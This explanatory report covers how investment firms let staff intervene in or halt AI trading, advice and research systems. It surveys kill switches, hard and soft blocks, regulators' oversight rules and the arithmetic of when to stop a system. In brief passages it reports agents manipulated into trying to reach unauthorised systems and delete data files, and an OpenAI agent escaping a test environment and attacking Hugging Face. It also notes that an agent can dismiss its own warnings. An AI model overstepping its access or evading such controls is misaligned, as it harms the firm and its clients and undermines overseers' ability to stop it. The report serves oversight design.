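# Human intervention in and interruption of AI systems in investment firms: proportionate policies and how to test them

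## Human intervention and interruption in an investment firm

Investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to digest research, place orders on markets and answer clients. Some of these systems act without a person approving each step, and any of them can go wrong, so firms give certain staff the power to correct or stop them. A human intervention changes what an AI system does while it keeps running, for example when a trader rejects an order or a risk manager lowers a limit. An interruption halts all or part of the system, and either a person or an automatic control can trigger it. Regulators have long expected firms that trade by algorithm to have these powers. In 2026 international bodies turned to the same problem in AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, often by using other software.

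Suppose a fund holds 200,000 shares in a company and its manager wants to sell them all over a day. An AI execution system splits the sale into orders of 500 shares. Soon after the start, a data feed stops reporting completed sales. The system's records now show that it has sold nothing and is behind schedule, so it speeds up to ten orders a second. If the market takes every order, the fund has no shares left after 40 seconds. After two minutes, the fund has sold 400,000 shares it does not own.

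Several people could intervene. The trader at the desk can pause the system, but may need a manager's permission to stop a client's sale. A risk manager can lower the system's limits, but only if someone alerts them. The broker that passes the orders to the exchange can refuse them, but it sees only small, ordinary-looking sales and has no copy of the fund's instruction. The software supplier knows the system best, but may be in another time zone and unavailable. An intervention policy has to specify in advance who acts, on what evidence and how soon.

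### Firms and their uses of AI

Investment firms include brokers, which carry out clients' orders; asset managers, which invest money for funds and other clients; proprietary traders, which trade with their own money; and automated advisers, which recommend or run portfolios largely through software. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. Its consultation report of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists systematic trading firms and large asset managers among the early adopters of machine learning. It also lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading, research, customer service and market surveillance among investment firms' current uses of AI.

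Three systems show how far these uses differ. A research summariser condenses company reports and news for analysts. A person must act on its output before any trade happens, so its errors cause harm slowly and often go unnoticed. For example, a summary might omit one condition from a profit forecast, and three analysts might then use the forecast in their valuations without that condition. An order-execution system, like the one in the fund's sale, turns an investment decision into orders and can lose money within seconds. A client-facing AI adviser answers questions and suggests investments, and in some firms it also places the resulting trades. Its mistakes affect people outside the firm, who may be unable to recognise bad advice.

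A system can also move from one of these groups to another. An analyst's summariser that gains permission to draft orders is close to being an execution system, even if the underlying model has not changed. The FSB's final report of 15 October 2026 warns that AI agents' actions and capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

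### What intervention and interruption demand of people

Intervention requires judgement about content. An analyst correcting a summary has to know what the company reported, and an adviser rejecting a recommendation has to know the client. To interrupt a system, a person needs the authority to stop it and has to act quickly. The trader who halts the fund's sale has to know that the orders are wrong, that stopping them is within the trader's power, and what the halted system will leave behind. The trader does not need to know that a data feed has failed.

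A firm may therefore want different people to hold the powers to intervene and to interrupt. It may also want staff to be able to interrupt the system for one share, client account or strategy while the rest continues. The two powers overlap, because a risk manager who lowers a trading limit to zero halts trading just as a stop button would.

### The range of actions

An overseer is a member of staff who monitors an AI system and may intervene. Overseers can choose from at least eight actions, which the table lists roughly in order of how much of the system's work each one stops.

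| Action | What the overseer does | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks for the reason behind an output | The system may keep acting while the overseer waits, and the explanation may be wrong |
| Reject | Refuses one output before it takes effect | The fault remains, and the next output may repeat it |
| Correct | Replaces a wrong output with a right one | Earlier outputs with the same error stay in use |
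| Tighten a limit | Lowers the size, value or rate that the system may reach | Wrong actions below the new limit still go through |
| Switch to manual operation | Hands the task to staff | Staff may lack the numbers, practice or reliable data to do it |
| Pause new actions | Stops new orders or recommendations | Orders already at the exchange can still trade |
| Cancel open orders | Withdraws orders that have not yet traded | Completed trades stand, and so do the positions they created |
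| Shut down | Turns the whole system off | Monitoring and hedging may stop too, and clients' requests wait unanswered |

The mildest actions are useless in the fund's sale. Orders go out at ten a second, too fast for anyone to query or reject them individually. Lowering the limit on the size of each order would not help either, because every order is small; the risk manager would have to limit the rate of orders or the total sold. A pause stops new orders but leaves those already at the exchange. Cancelling those orders, which the industry calls kill functionality, withdraws whatever has not traded by the time the cancellation message arrives.

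At that point the fund is still short 400,000 shares and has to buy them back. Every 10p the price rises in the meantime costs it £40,000. Buying at once may push the price up, while buying slowly leaves the fund exposed for longer. The manager could ask the exchange to undo the trades, but whether it will depends on its rules. None of the listed actions closes a position, so someone has to decide to close it and then make the trades.

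The list is ordered by how much activity each action stops, but a more severe action can do more harm than a milder one. Suppose a proprietary trader's system buys shares and sells index futures against them, so that the firm loses little if the whole market falls. If an overseer shuts the system down between the purchase and the sale, the firm holds the shares without that protection. Few clients would notice if a client-facing adviser's system were shut down on a quiet afternoon, but a shutdown during a sharp fall in prices would leave some of them unable to sell.

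Correction is the difficult step for the summariser. An analyst can quickly fix the faulty text, but copies of the old summary may remain in emails, spreadsheets and investment committee papers. The firm can withdraw them only if it has recorded who received which summary.

### Safe states

These leftovers are the reason to define a safe state, the condition in which a firm should leave a stopped system, including its open orders, positions and client requests. For the fund, this means no live orders at the exchange, a count of shares sold taken from the broker's records, not the failed feed, and a named person who is now responsible for the client's instruction. The hedging system may need to trade more before it halts, with the overseer letting it complete its futures sale under a tight limit. A client who has approved a trade with an automated adviser needs to learn whether it went through,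 and needs a person to call if it did not. The summariser's safe state is the simplest, since analysts can go back to the original documents.

An instruction to "stop the system" is incomplete without such a description. One overseer could obey it by pausing new orders and another by cutting the power, and these actions would leave the firm with quite different risks.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

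Automatic controls can act before any overseer does. A hard block rejects an order or action, and the user cannot override it at the point of entry. A soft block shows a warning, which the user can override to continue.

Either kind works only if it measures the right quantity. A hard block on single orders above 50,000 shares would never have triggered during the fund's sale. One on total sales above the client's instruction would have stopped the selling after 40 seconds, provided that it took its sales count from a source other than the broken feed.

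A hard block will eventually delay an unusually large order that a client has good reason to place, while staff find someone who can change the limit. A soft block avoids that delay by relying on the user's judgement, but that safeguard weakens when warnings are frequent and usually wrong, because people learn to click through them.

Soft blocks also depend on a person reading the warning. If an AI agent enters the orders, it may be able to dismiss the warning itself. The block then works only if the firm sends the warning to a member of staff and holds the action until that person answers. The FSB's June draft included controls of this kind among its steps for agents. Firms can define actions that an agent may never take and others that need human approval at a checkpoint. For financial transactions, they can require human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and they can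 deny agents access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment.

One test suggests why the control should sit outside the agent. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A written instruction to the agent to stay within its limits would be a weak safeguard against that, and withholding the access is a stronger one.

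### The FSB's six forms of oversight

Blocks and stop buttons still leave open how closely a person should watch the system in ordinary running. The FSB's June draft named six common forms of human oversight:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The FSB thought this might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, and gave the approval of a health insurance claim as its example.
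- AI-in-the-loop: software helps people to monitor the AI system, for instance by raising alerts to which they respond. The FSB expected firms to need this more as their AI uses multiply.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts, and a person steps in periodically or only where necessary. A chatbot might handle routine enquiries and call a member of staff when it detects that a customer is frustrated.
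- Human-in-command: people decide how much autonomy the system has, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect, without reviewing single decisions. The FSB aimed this form at highly autonomous systems such as agents.
- Kill switch: a mechanism that lets people halt or constrain the system. It ranges from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from automatic to human operation, so the FSB's term takes in some interventions as well as interruptions.
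- Contestability: a way for people to appeal against an output and obtain redress, as when a customer challenges a refused loan.

The list contains different kinds of measures, and a firm uses more than one. For any given decision, the firm chooses between requiring human approval and having a person step in only when necessary. An overseer may have a kill switch under either arrangement, and contestability lets the customer challenge a decision. A well-run execution system would probably combine limits set by senior staff, a trader who monitors it, software that alerts the trader and a way to cancel orders. The client-facing adviser also needs a route for complaints.

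Having a person approve every step also becomes unworkable for many agents. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports the FSB's observation that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, any of which may go wrong before staff can react. A firm therefore has to choose which steps a person should review.

The FSB asked for meaningful oversight, whatever form it takes, with people having the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The fund's trader could lack any of these. The trader cannot see the fault if the screen shows only the system's own sales figures, lacks authority if he or she has to find a manager first, and has less incentive to intervene if there is a bonus for finishing orders on time. The FSB also warned against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, and suggested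 that firms investigate overseers who approve everything an agent recommends. Such a record might mean that the agent is very good or that the overseers are not reading its recommendations.

The final report kept much of this approach and was firmer about agents. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek trade report, the FSB still ties the intensity of oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use, the same five factors as in June. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* describes two notable additions. The FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and it wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger is a condition the firm defines in advance that requires approval, intervention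 or interruption.

The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. None of these accounts lists the six forms or mentions a change to them, so a firm that copies the June definitions into its policy should compare them with the October text.

### IOSCO's four levels

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published its own toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), describes risk areas, tools for oversight and indicators for monitoring the use of AI, but does not mention levels of human oversight. The four levels appear in *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, published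 by the software vendor ipushpull. Ipushpull sells a product built around the same four points, so a firm needs to check its wording against IOSCO's before relying on it.

In ipushpull's account, human involvement has four levels. Under human-in-control, a person decides everything and AI plays no active part. Under human-in-the-loop, the AI acts, but a person approves the work at each gate before it continues. Under human-on-the-loop, the system works by itself while someone watches and can intervene. Under human-out-of-the-loop, nobody reviews the system's actions as they happen.

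Unlike the FSB's forms, these levels make up a scale, so a supervisor can ask where a given workflow sits on it and expect a single answer. The scale includes a system that nobody watches, which the FSB's list does not name, but ipushpull's version of the scale does not include a kill switch or a right of appeal. A firm that reported only its level would tell a supervisor how often people look at the system, but very little about what they can do when they see something wrong.

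Ipushpull adds that no large financial institution lets agents handle live trading risk with humans out of the loop. It says post-trade work has moved furthest towards having humans only monitor the agents, because errors there cost less. The firm offers no data for either claim, though its reasoning for the second is sound.

The labels are easy to confuse. Human-in-control and the FSB's human-in-command sound alike, but the first describes an arrangement with no active AI and the second describes one with a highly autonomous system. Usage is even looser outside the two bodies. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* describes a conference at which Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" for an arrangement in which an agent may prepare work but takes no binding action without sign-off. The FSB would call that human-in-the-loop. A policy is safer if it spells out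 the act, for example "a trader approves each order before it leaves the firm", and adds the label afterwards, if at all.

### Proportionality

Proportionality means matching the strength and burden of a control to the harm it can prevent and the harm it can cause. The FSB's practices are voluntary, and it suggested more robust ones for large, complex and highly connected institutions and for AI in critical functions. Smaller firms, and firms using AI for lower-risk purposes, could adopt only the practices relevant to them, or modify them.

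However, a firm's size can be a misleading guide to its risk. A small proprietary trader with a fast execution system can lose its capital in minutes, while a summariser at a large asset manager may at worst waste a few hours of an analyst's time. A proportionate policy also takes account of the harm a control can do. Requiring a person to approve each of the fund's 400 orders would have prevented the overselling, but it would also have made the sale slow and expensive on every ordinary day, and the trader would probably have started approving orders without looking well before the last one. A hard block on the total sold causes almost no delay or expense until it is triggered.

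## What laws and guidance require

The law sets minimum controls, and a firm can choose to add more. If a regulation requires firms to be able to cancel orders, a supervisor can penalise a firm that can't, however rarely it would need to. Guidance has less force. It explains how a supervisor interprets a binding rule, or what an international body considers good practice, and a firm can depart from it if it meets the underlying rule in another way. Most of the detailed binding rules concern trading orders, and lawmakers wrote them before firms had AI agents. Almost everything regulators have written about agents is guidance.

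### Which trading EU law covers

The main EU law is MiFID II, the directive on markets in financial instruments. Its Article 17 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits, controls against erroneous orders and a plan for system failures. They must also tell their supervisor that they trade this way, and the supervisor can ask for details of their strategies and limits. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements and applies directly in every member state.

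Neither text specifically addresses AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains how it interprets them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026). ESMA treats trading as algorithmic whenever a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, other than where to send it. Having a person approve the trade may reduce a firm's risk, but it does not exempt the firm from these duties, because the computer has still determined the parameter.

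The execution system in the fund's sale falls within this definition. The research summariser falls outside it as long as it only informs a trader and no algorithm executes the resulting trade. If the firm let the summariser draft orders with a price and a quantity, the firm would be trading by algorithm, even if an analyst approved every order.

The fund's manager may still fall outside the rules, because MiFID II exempts managers of collective funds and Article 17 applies to them only if they are members or participants of a trading venue. The broker is covered. In ESMA's view, when one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, the executing firm is responsible for complying with the regulation. The law firm CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). A broker with that responsibility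 would at least want to know the size of the client's instruction, which the broker in the fund's sale did not know.

### Cancelling orders and shutting down

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), as adopted, requires a firm to have kill functionality, meaning it must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, an overseer trying to stop one faulty strategy would have to cancel all of the firm's orders.

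Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The firm also needs a written policy on when to use it.

Article 14 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. This comes close to a duty to define a safe state, although the regulation does not use that term. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year.

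Article 10 also requires a yearly stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test must cover the controls as well as the trading systems, so a firm cannot just show that it can cancel a few orders when trading is light.

A firm keeps all these duties when it buys its software from a supplier. ESMA expects contracts to let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. An arrangement in which only the fund's software supplier could halt the sale would not meet that expectation.

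### Limits, throttles and blocks

Before an order reaches the market, Article 15 requires the firm to apply limits on the order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages the firm sends. Only the message limit could have stopped the fund's small orders, and only if the firm had set it below ten orders a second.

The execution throttle is better suited to this fault. It counts how many times a strategy has run and disables the system when the count reaches a limit the firm set in advance. Only a designated staff member can then switch it back on. A throttle set at 400 orders would have stopped the fund's system at 200,000 shares, the exact amount in the client's instruction, without tracking how many shares had sold. The regulation doesn't list what the staff member must check before restarting the system, so someone in a hurry could restart it with the same fault.

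The European Commission's text also requires a firm to count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. ESMA builds on this for large orders that an algorithm splits up. It expects firms to check the total size of the small orders against the original order, citing the risk of loops in the executing algorithm. The fund had almost exactly this problem. A count of orders sent would have kept working when the feed of completed sales failed, although the firm would have had to subtract any orders it cancelled before they were filled.

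ESMA reads Article 15 as requiring hard blocks. Traders must not bypass them by changing the limit or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, and a block that the trading desk can lift does not count as hard. Firms set the limits themselves, but their trading, risk and compliance functions must all help set them.

The regulation allows a firm to submit an order blocked for exceeding a limit, but only in exceptional circumstances, for one specific trade, and after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The firm can therefore submit a legitimate but unusually large client order without raising the limit for other orders.

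ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. It says they should trigger at lower thresholds than the hard blocks and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. To discourage people from clicking through, it recommends making the trader do something active to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again, but this would not slow down an AI agent.

### Monitoring and the five-second alert

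Under Article 16 a firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders. Its systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The people who receive the alert must respond "in a timely manner", with no fixed deadline, and the firm must have a process for acting as soon as possible.

The difference matters because the fund sells 5,000 shares a second. If exceeding the client's instruction counts as the event, the fund may have oversold by 25,000 shares when the alert arrives. If the trader then takes a minute to read it, find the right screen and stop the system, the fund oversells by another 300,000, even though the firm has met the only numerical deadline in the article.

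The regulation assigns the monitoring to the trader in charge, the risk management function "or" an independent risk control function. ESMA reads this as requiring two lines of defence, the trader and a risk function that does not report to the trader, although a firm could read the "or" as a choice among the three. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge them.

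Article 17 of the same regulation requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those parties provide the data in real time. In this reconciliation, the fund's broken feed would have shown up as a growing gap between the system's record and the broker's.

### The annual self-assessment and AI

Article 9 requires the firm to review its algorithms, governance and continuity plans every year and write a validation report. The risk management function drafts the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. ESMA wants the assessment to state, article by article, whether the firm complies with the regulation.

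ESMA treats this exercise as the main place for a firm to show how it controls AI in its trading, and asks supervisors to look for AI in it. ESMA also concludes that a firm's algorithms should be explainable, because Article 2 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. Compliance staff could understand in general how a neural network turns market data into a trading signal but be unable to explain why it sold a particular share when it did.

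Firms also have to test an algorithm again after any material change, which is a problem when a model keeps changing. ESMA's examples of changes that should make a firm consider new tests include retraining a machine learning component and changing the logic of a kill switch. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. It expects firms to consider signals from deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI when they set order limits, even if a conventional algorithm places the resulting orders.

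The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. ESMA (2026) announced it as a tool to help national supervisors work in the same way. CMS still advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. This seems right, because ESMA encourages supervisors to use it in authorisations and on-site inspections. The Central Bank of Ireland had passed it on to Irish firms by 20 April (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

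### Automated advice

To protect clients from bad advice, which these trading controls do not address, MiFID II requires firms to recommend only suitable investments, whether a person or a program produces the recommendation. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) apply this duty to automated advice. Firms should have procedures to detect errors in the algorithm and deal with them, for example by suspending advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable or unlawful. They should also have enough staff and technology to review the system's advice.

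Suppose an automated adviser misreads one answer in its questionnaire and treats cautious clients as risk-tolerant. Suspending the service stops new clients from receiving the wrong portfolio, but clients who signed up last week still hold it. To correct this, the firm needs a record of who received advice from the faulty version. The guidelines do not specify how many bad recommendations justify a suspension or how quickly the firm must suspend the service.

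### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit stop requirement in any of these texts, but it covers little of what investment firms do. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
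- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decline to use the system at all
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 in turn requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

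Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. An investment firm that lends to individual clients against their shares could fall under the creditworthiness category if it uses AI to assess borrowers. The annex also covers recruitment and some decisions about staff, so a proprietary trader that buys software to rank job applicants may have to oversee that software under the Act, although this requirement does not cover its trading system.

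Trading and portfolio management are not on the list, probably because the annex targets a different kind of harm. The Commission can add a use if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan can shut a person out of housing or reproduce discrimination, whereas a runaway trading system mainly threatens money and orderly markets, which financial law already protects. The omission may not be permanent, since ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review. CMS warns that adding trading could damage competitiveness and innovation in EU markets.

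AI that advises clients directly has a lighter duty under the Act. As ESMA also notes, it falls under the transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people. Clients who know that the adviser is a machine might ask for a person, but these rules do not give them a right to one.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates that month. A trading firm can still use Article 14 as a design checklist, and the article's mention of a safe state is more useful than most of the trading rules on that point.

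### The United States and the United Kingdom

The closest American equivalent to the EU's trading limits is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Their controls must block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they look like duplicates. Brokers must directly and exclusively manage these controls, review them regularly and have their chief executive certify them every year.

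The rule does not expressly require kill functionality or set a deadline for alerts. Its strength is that every order must pass through the broker's own controls, so the broker cannot rely on a customer's assurances about its AI. The rule does not apply directly to asset managers and automated advisers that trade through a broker.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond what their user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider where to place a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. The report creates no new requirements, but the existing rules on supervising a broker's business apply whatever technology the broker uses.

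The United Kingdom copied the EU regulation into its own law when it left the EU's single market. Article 12 of the UK version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) as it stood on 31 December 2020, has the same duty to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. Britain has been moving inherited EU law into its regulators' rulebooks, so firms should check the current version. ESMA's briefing has no authority in the UK, but CMS thinks it is worth consulting because the underlying rules are so similar.

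The UK also makes named people responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must certify each year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit to do so. A manager who approved an AI system without asking who could stop it would have difficulty showing that they took reasonable steps.

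### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions in November 2025. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. It would base human oversight and other controls on that assessment. The approach resembles the FSB's and covers advice and research as well as trading.

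In its code of conduct, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) expects firms with electronic trading systems to be able to stop a system from sending orders immediately and to cancel orders already in the market.

In its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, the SFC treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses. It expects a person to check the accuracy of the output for these uses before it reaches the client. An AI adviser that answers clients directly while staff only monitor the conversation would not meet that expectation. The same product could be lawful in the EU, where the AI Act does not list it as high-risk and the suitability rules do not require a person to review each answer.

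### The FSB's final report

The FSB tried to give authorities in all these places a common reference. Under its June draft, firms that followed the voluntary practices would still have to comply with local law. The final report of 15 October 2026 keeps the draft's basic structure. Four of its 12 practices concern governance across the firm, and PYMNTS describes the other eight as a framework for managing AI risks from inception to retirement.

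Responsibility starts with the board and senior management. InfoCom reports that firms should assess the materiality and risk of each use at the outset and again during operation. Where feasible, they should choose more explainable systems or consider controls that compensate for the lack of an explanation. The FSB also counts not adopting AI as a risk, because a firm may become less competitive and less able to detect cyber threats. A firm setting an intervention policy should therefore weigh the harm from needless shutdowns and excessive approval requirements.

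According to CNA, the FSB strengthened the passages on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions and the technology's distinct risks. Policymakers had also become more worried after incidents including an OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment in July and its attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Risk-based approval triggers are the most practical of the proposed changes, because they can cover more than the single transactions to which the draft's thresholds apply. In the fund's sale, a trigger could be based on the total sold, the rate of selling or a disagreement between two records. A firm could also require approval when an agent gains access to a new tool.

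The FSB dropped its "synthetic employees" advice, which had invited firms to adapt their human resources controls to agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). But a job description is written for someone who understands its purpose, and an agent told to finish a share sale by the market close might prioritize the deadline over the number of shares.

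### The instruments compared

The table sets out the duties that bear most directly on intervention and interruption.

| Instrument | Firms covered | Duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II Article 17 and Regulation 2017/589 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm, and some exempt members of trading venues | Cancel orders, set limits, monitor in real time, shut down without disorder, assess yearly | Binding |
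| ESMA's 2026 briefing | The same firms and their supervisors | Include AI in the self-assessment, keep traders from overriding hard blocks, use soft blocks | Non-binding reading of the binding rules |
| ESMA's suitability guidelines | EU firms that advise clients or manage their portfolios | Detect algorithm errors and, where necessary, suspend advice | Guidance; national supervisors must comply or explain |
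| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Enable people to override, intervene and stop in a safe state | Binding; applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with market access | Block erroneous orders and those above credit or capital limits | Binding |
| FINRA's 2026 report | US brokers | Consider human checkpoints, tracking and restrictions for agents | Guidance |
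| UK version of Regulation 2017/589 | UK firms that trade by algorithm | Cancel unexecuted orders immediately, with limits and monitoring like the EU's | Binding |
| UK senior managers regime | Senior managers and certified staff of UK firms | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Binding |
| MAS's proposed guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | Match oversight to each use's impact, complexity and reliance on AI | Guidance, proposed in November 2025 |
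| SFC's code and 2024 circular | Licensed firms in Hong Kong | Stop and cancel orders; check generative AI's output in high-risk uses | Not law in themselves, but breaches can count against a firm's licence |
| FSB's final report | All types of financial institution | Set risk-based approval triggers for agents; oversee higher-risk uses more intensively | Voluntary |

### What the texts leave open

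None of these instruments specifies how fast a person must respond. The EU trading regulation sets numerical requirements for systems, such as alerts within five seconds and stress tests at twice the peak volume, but not for the people who respond to the alerts. It uses "immediately" to describe how quickly the cancel function must work once someone uses it. The recitals, which explain the regulation's aims, allow the response to take account of "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". A firm could therefore argue that a slow strategy doesn't need overnight staff, though a supervisor could reply that the strategy was too large to leave unattended.

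The texts also set no standard for how reliable human overseers must be. Firms do not have to show that their overseers catch any minimum proportion of faults, and no rule limits how often overseers may halt a system that is working properly. The EU regulation requires firms to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, but not to measure whether those staff then make the right decision.

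The rules also don't fix how many systems one person may watch or what evidence should justify a restart. Lawmakers had some reason to leave these numbers out, since a one-minute limit would be far too slow for the fund's sale and needlessly strict for a research summary that nobody will use until the next morning. Each firm therefore has to choose and defend its own figures. In the EU, a firm can record them in its annual self-assessment, and a supervisor who finds only "in a timely manner" there can ask the firm to specify the time in seconds.

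## How speed and the cost of error set a proportionate response

A firm can work out how many seconds it has from the rate at which the system acts. Its exposure is the amount of activity that goes through between the start of a fault and the moment the stop takes effect:

exposure = rate of activity × (detection time + decision time + action time)

Detection time lasts until a person or program notices the problem. Decision time covers working out what is wrong and choosing a response, and action time runs from that choice until the system has stopped. A review by the American research organisation MITRE describes a similar division by Curry and Gai (1976), who split the response to a failure into detection, identification and corrective action. An operator who misunderstands how the system works can make a mistake at any of these three stages.

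Suppose a system places orders worth €1 million a second and develops a fault. The alert reaches the trader after 5 seconds, the trader takes 50 seconds to understand it, and stopping the system takes another 15. In those 70 seconds, the firm makes €70 million of trades. An automatic limit of €10 million would have stopped the system after 10 seconds. If reversing the trades costs 20 basis points (0.2% of their value), the firm loses €140,000 with the human response and €20,000 with the limit.

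If the system traded more slowly, at €100,000 a second, the trader would stop it after €7 million of trades, before it reached the limit. The two controls allow the same exposure at about €143,000 a second, so in this firm the limit is essential for systems that trade faster than that and a backstop for slower ones.

The constant 20 basis points probably understates the cost of a slow response. A larger position usually costs more per euro to reverse, because the firm's own trades move the price. At 50 basis points, reversing the €70 million would cost €350,000.

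Detection can take up nearly all of the time it takes to respond to an error. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) describes an American trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it was insolvent, so a faster stop button would not have helped.

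Automatic limits have a drawback as well, since each check delays the order. The Chicago Fed also reports that the futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits to speed up its trading before a rogue trader cost it $141.5 million in February 2008.

The formula also works for systems that don't trade. If an automated adviser gives 30 clients a day an unsuitable portfolio and nobody notices for eight working days, its exposure is 240 clients. Suspending the service in a minute instead of an hour would change little, but a daily check of the recommendations would cut the exposure to about 30 clients.

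### The probability that justifies a stop

An overseer usually has to act before knowing whether there is a fault. Call the probability of a fault p. Let C be the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss that a justified stop avoids. If the overseer stops the system, the firm pays C for nothing with probability 1 − p. If the overseer lets it run, the firm suffers the avoidable loss L with probability p. Stopping is better when

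p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

With C at €20,000 and L at €980,000, the threshold is 2%.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the stopping rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives an equivalent rule for software that sorts cases into classes. Its example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

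With a 2% threshold, most stops will turn out to be needless. Of 50 stops made exactly at the threshold, 49 would be needless and would cost €980,000 in total, the same as the loss that the fiftieth avoids. A manager who reprimands traders for every needless stop therefore teaches them to wait too long.

Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, an easy mistake here. In the example, an unchecked fault would cost €1 million, and stopping costs €20,000 whether or not there is a fault, so the stop avoids only €980,000. Deducting the cost of the stop hardly changes the threshold when the stop is cheap. But if the stop costs €400,000, the correct threshold is 40%, and a firm that forgets the deduction will put it at 29%.

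### When stopping does harm

The table shows how the threshold changes when a stop has side effects. The amounts are illustrative, and in each case an unchecked fault would cost €1 million.

| Situation | Cost of a needless stop (C) | Loss a justified stop avoids (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop | €20,000 | €980,000 | 2% |
| Stop that leaves a position unhedged, at an expected extra cost of €180,000 | €200,000 | €800,000 | 20% |
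| Stop that leaves 2,000 clients unable to sell in a falling market, at €150 each | €320,000 | €680,000 | 32% |
| Stop after the system completes its hedge under a tight limit | €30,000 | €970,000 | 3% |

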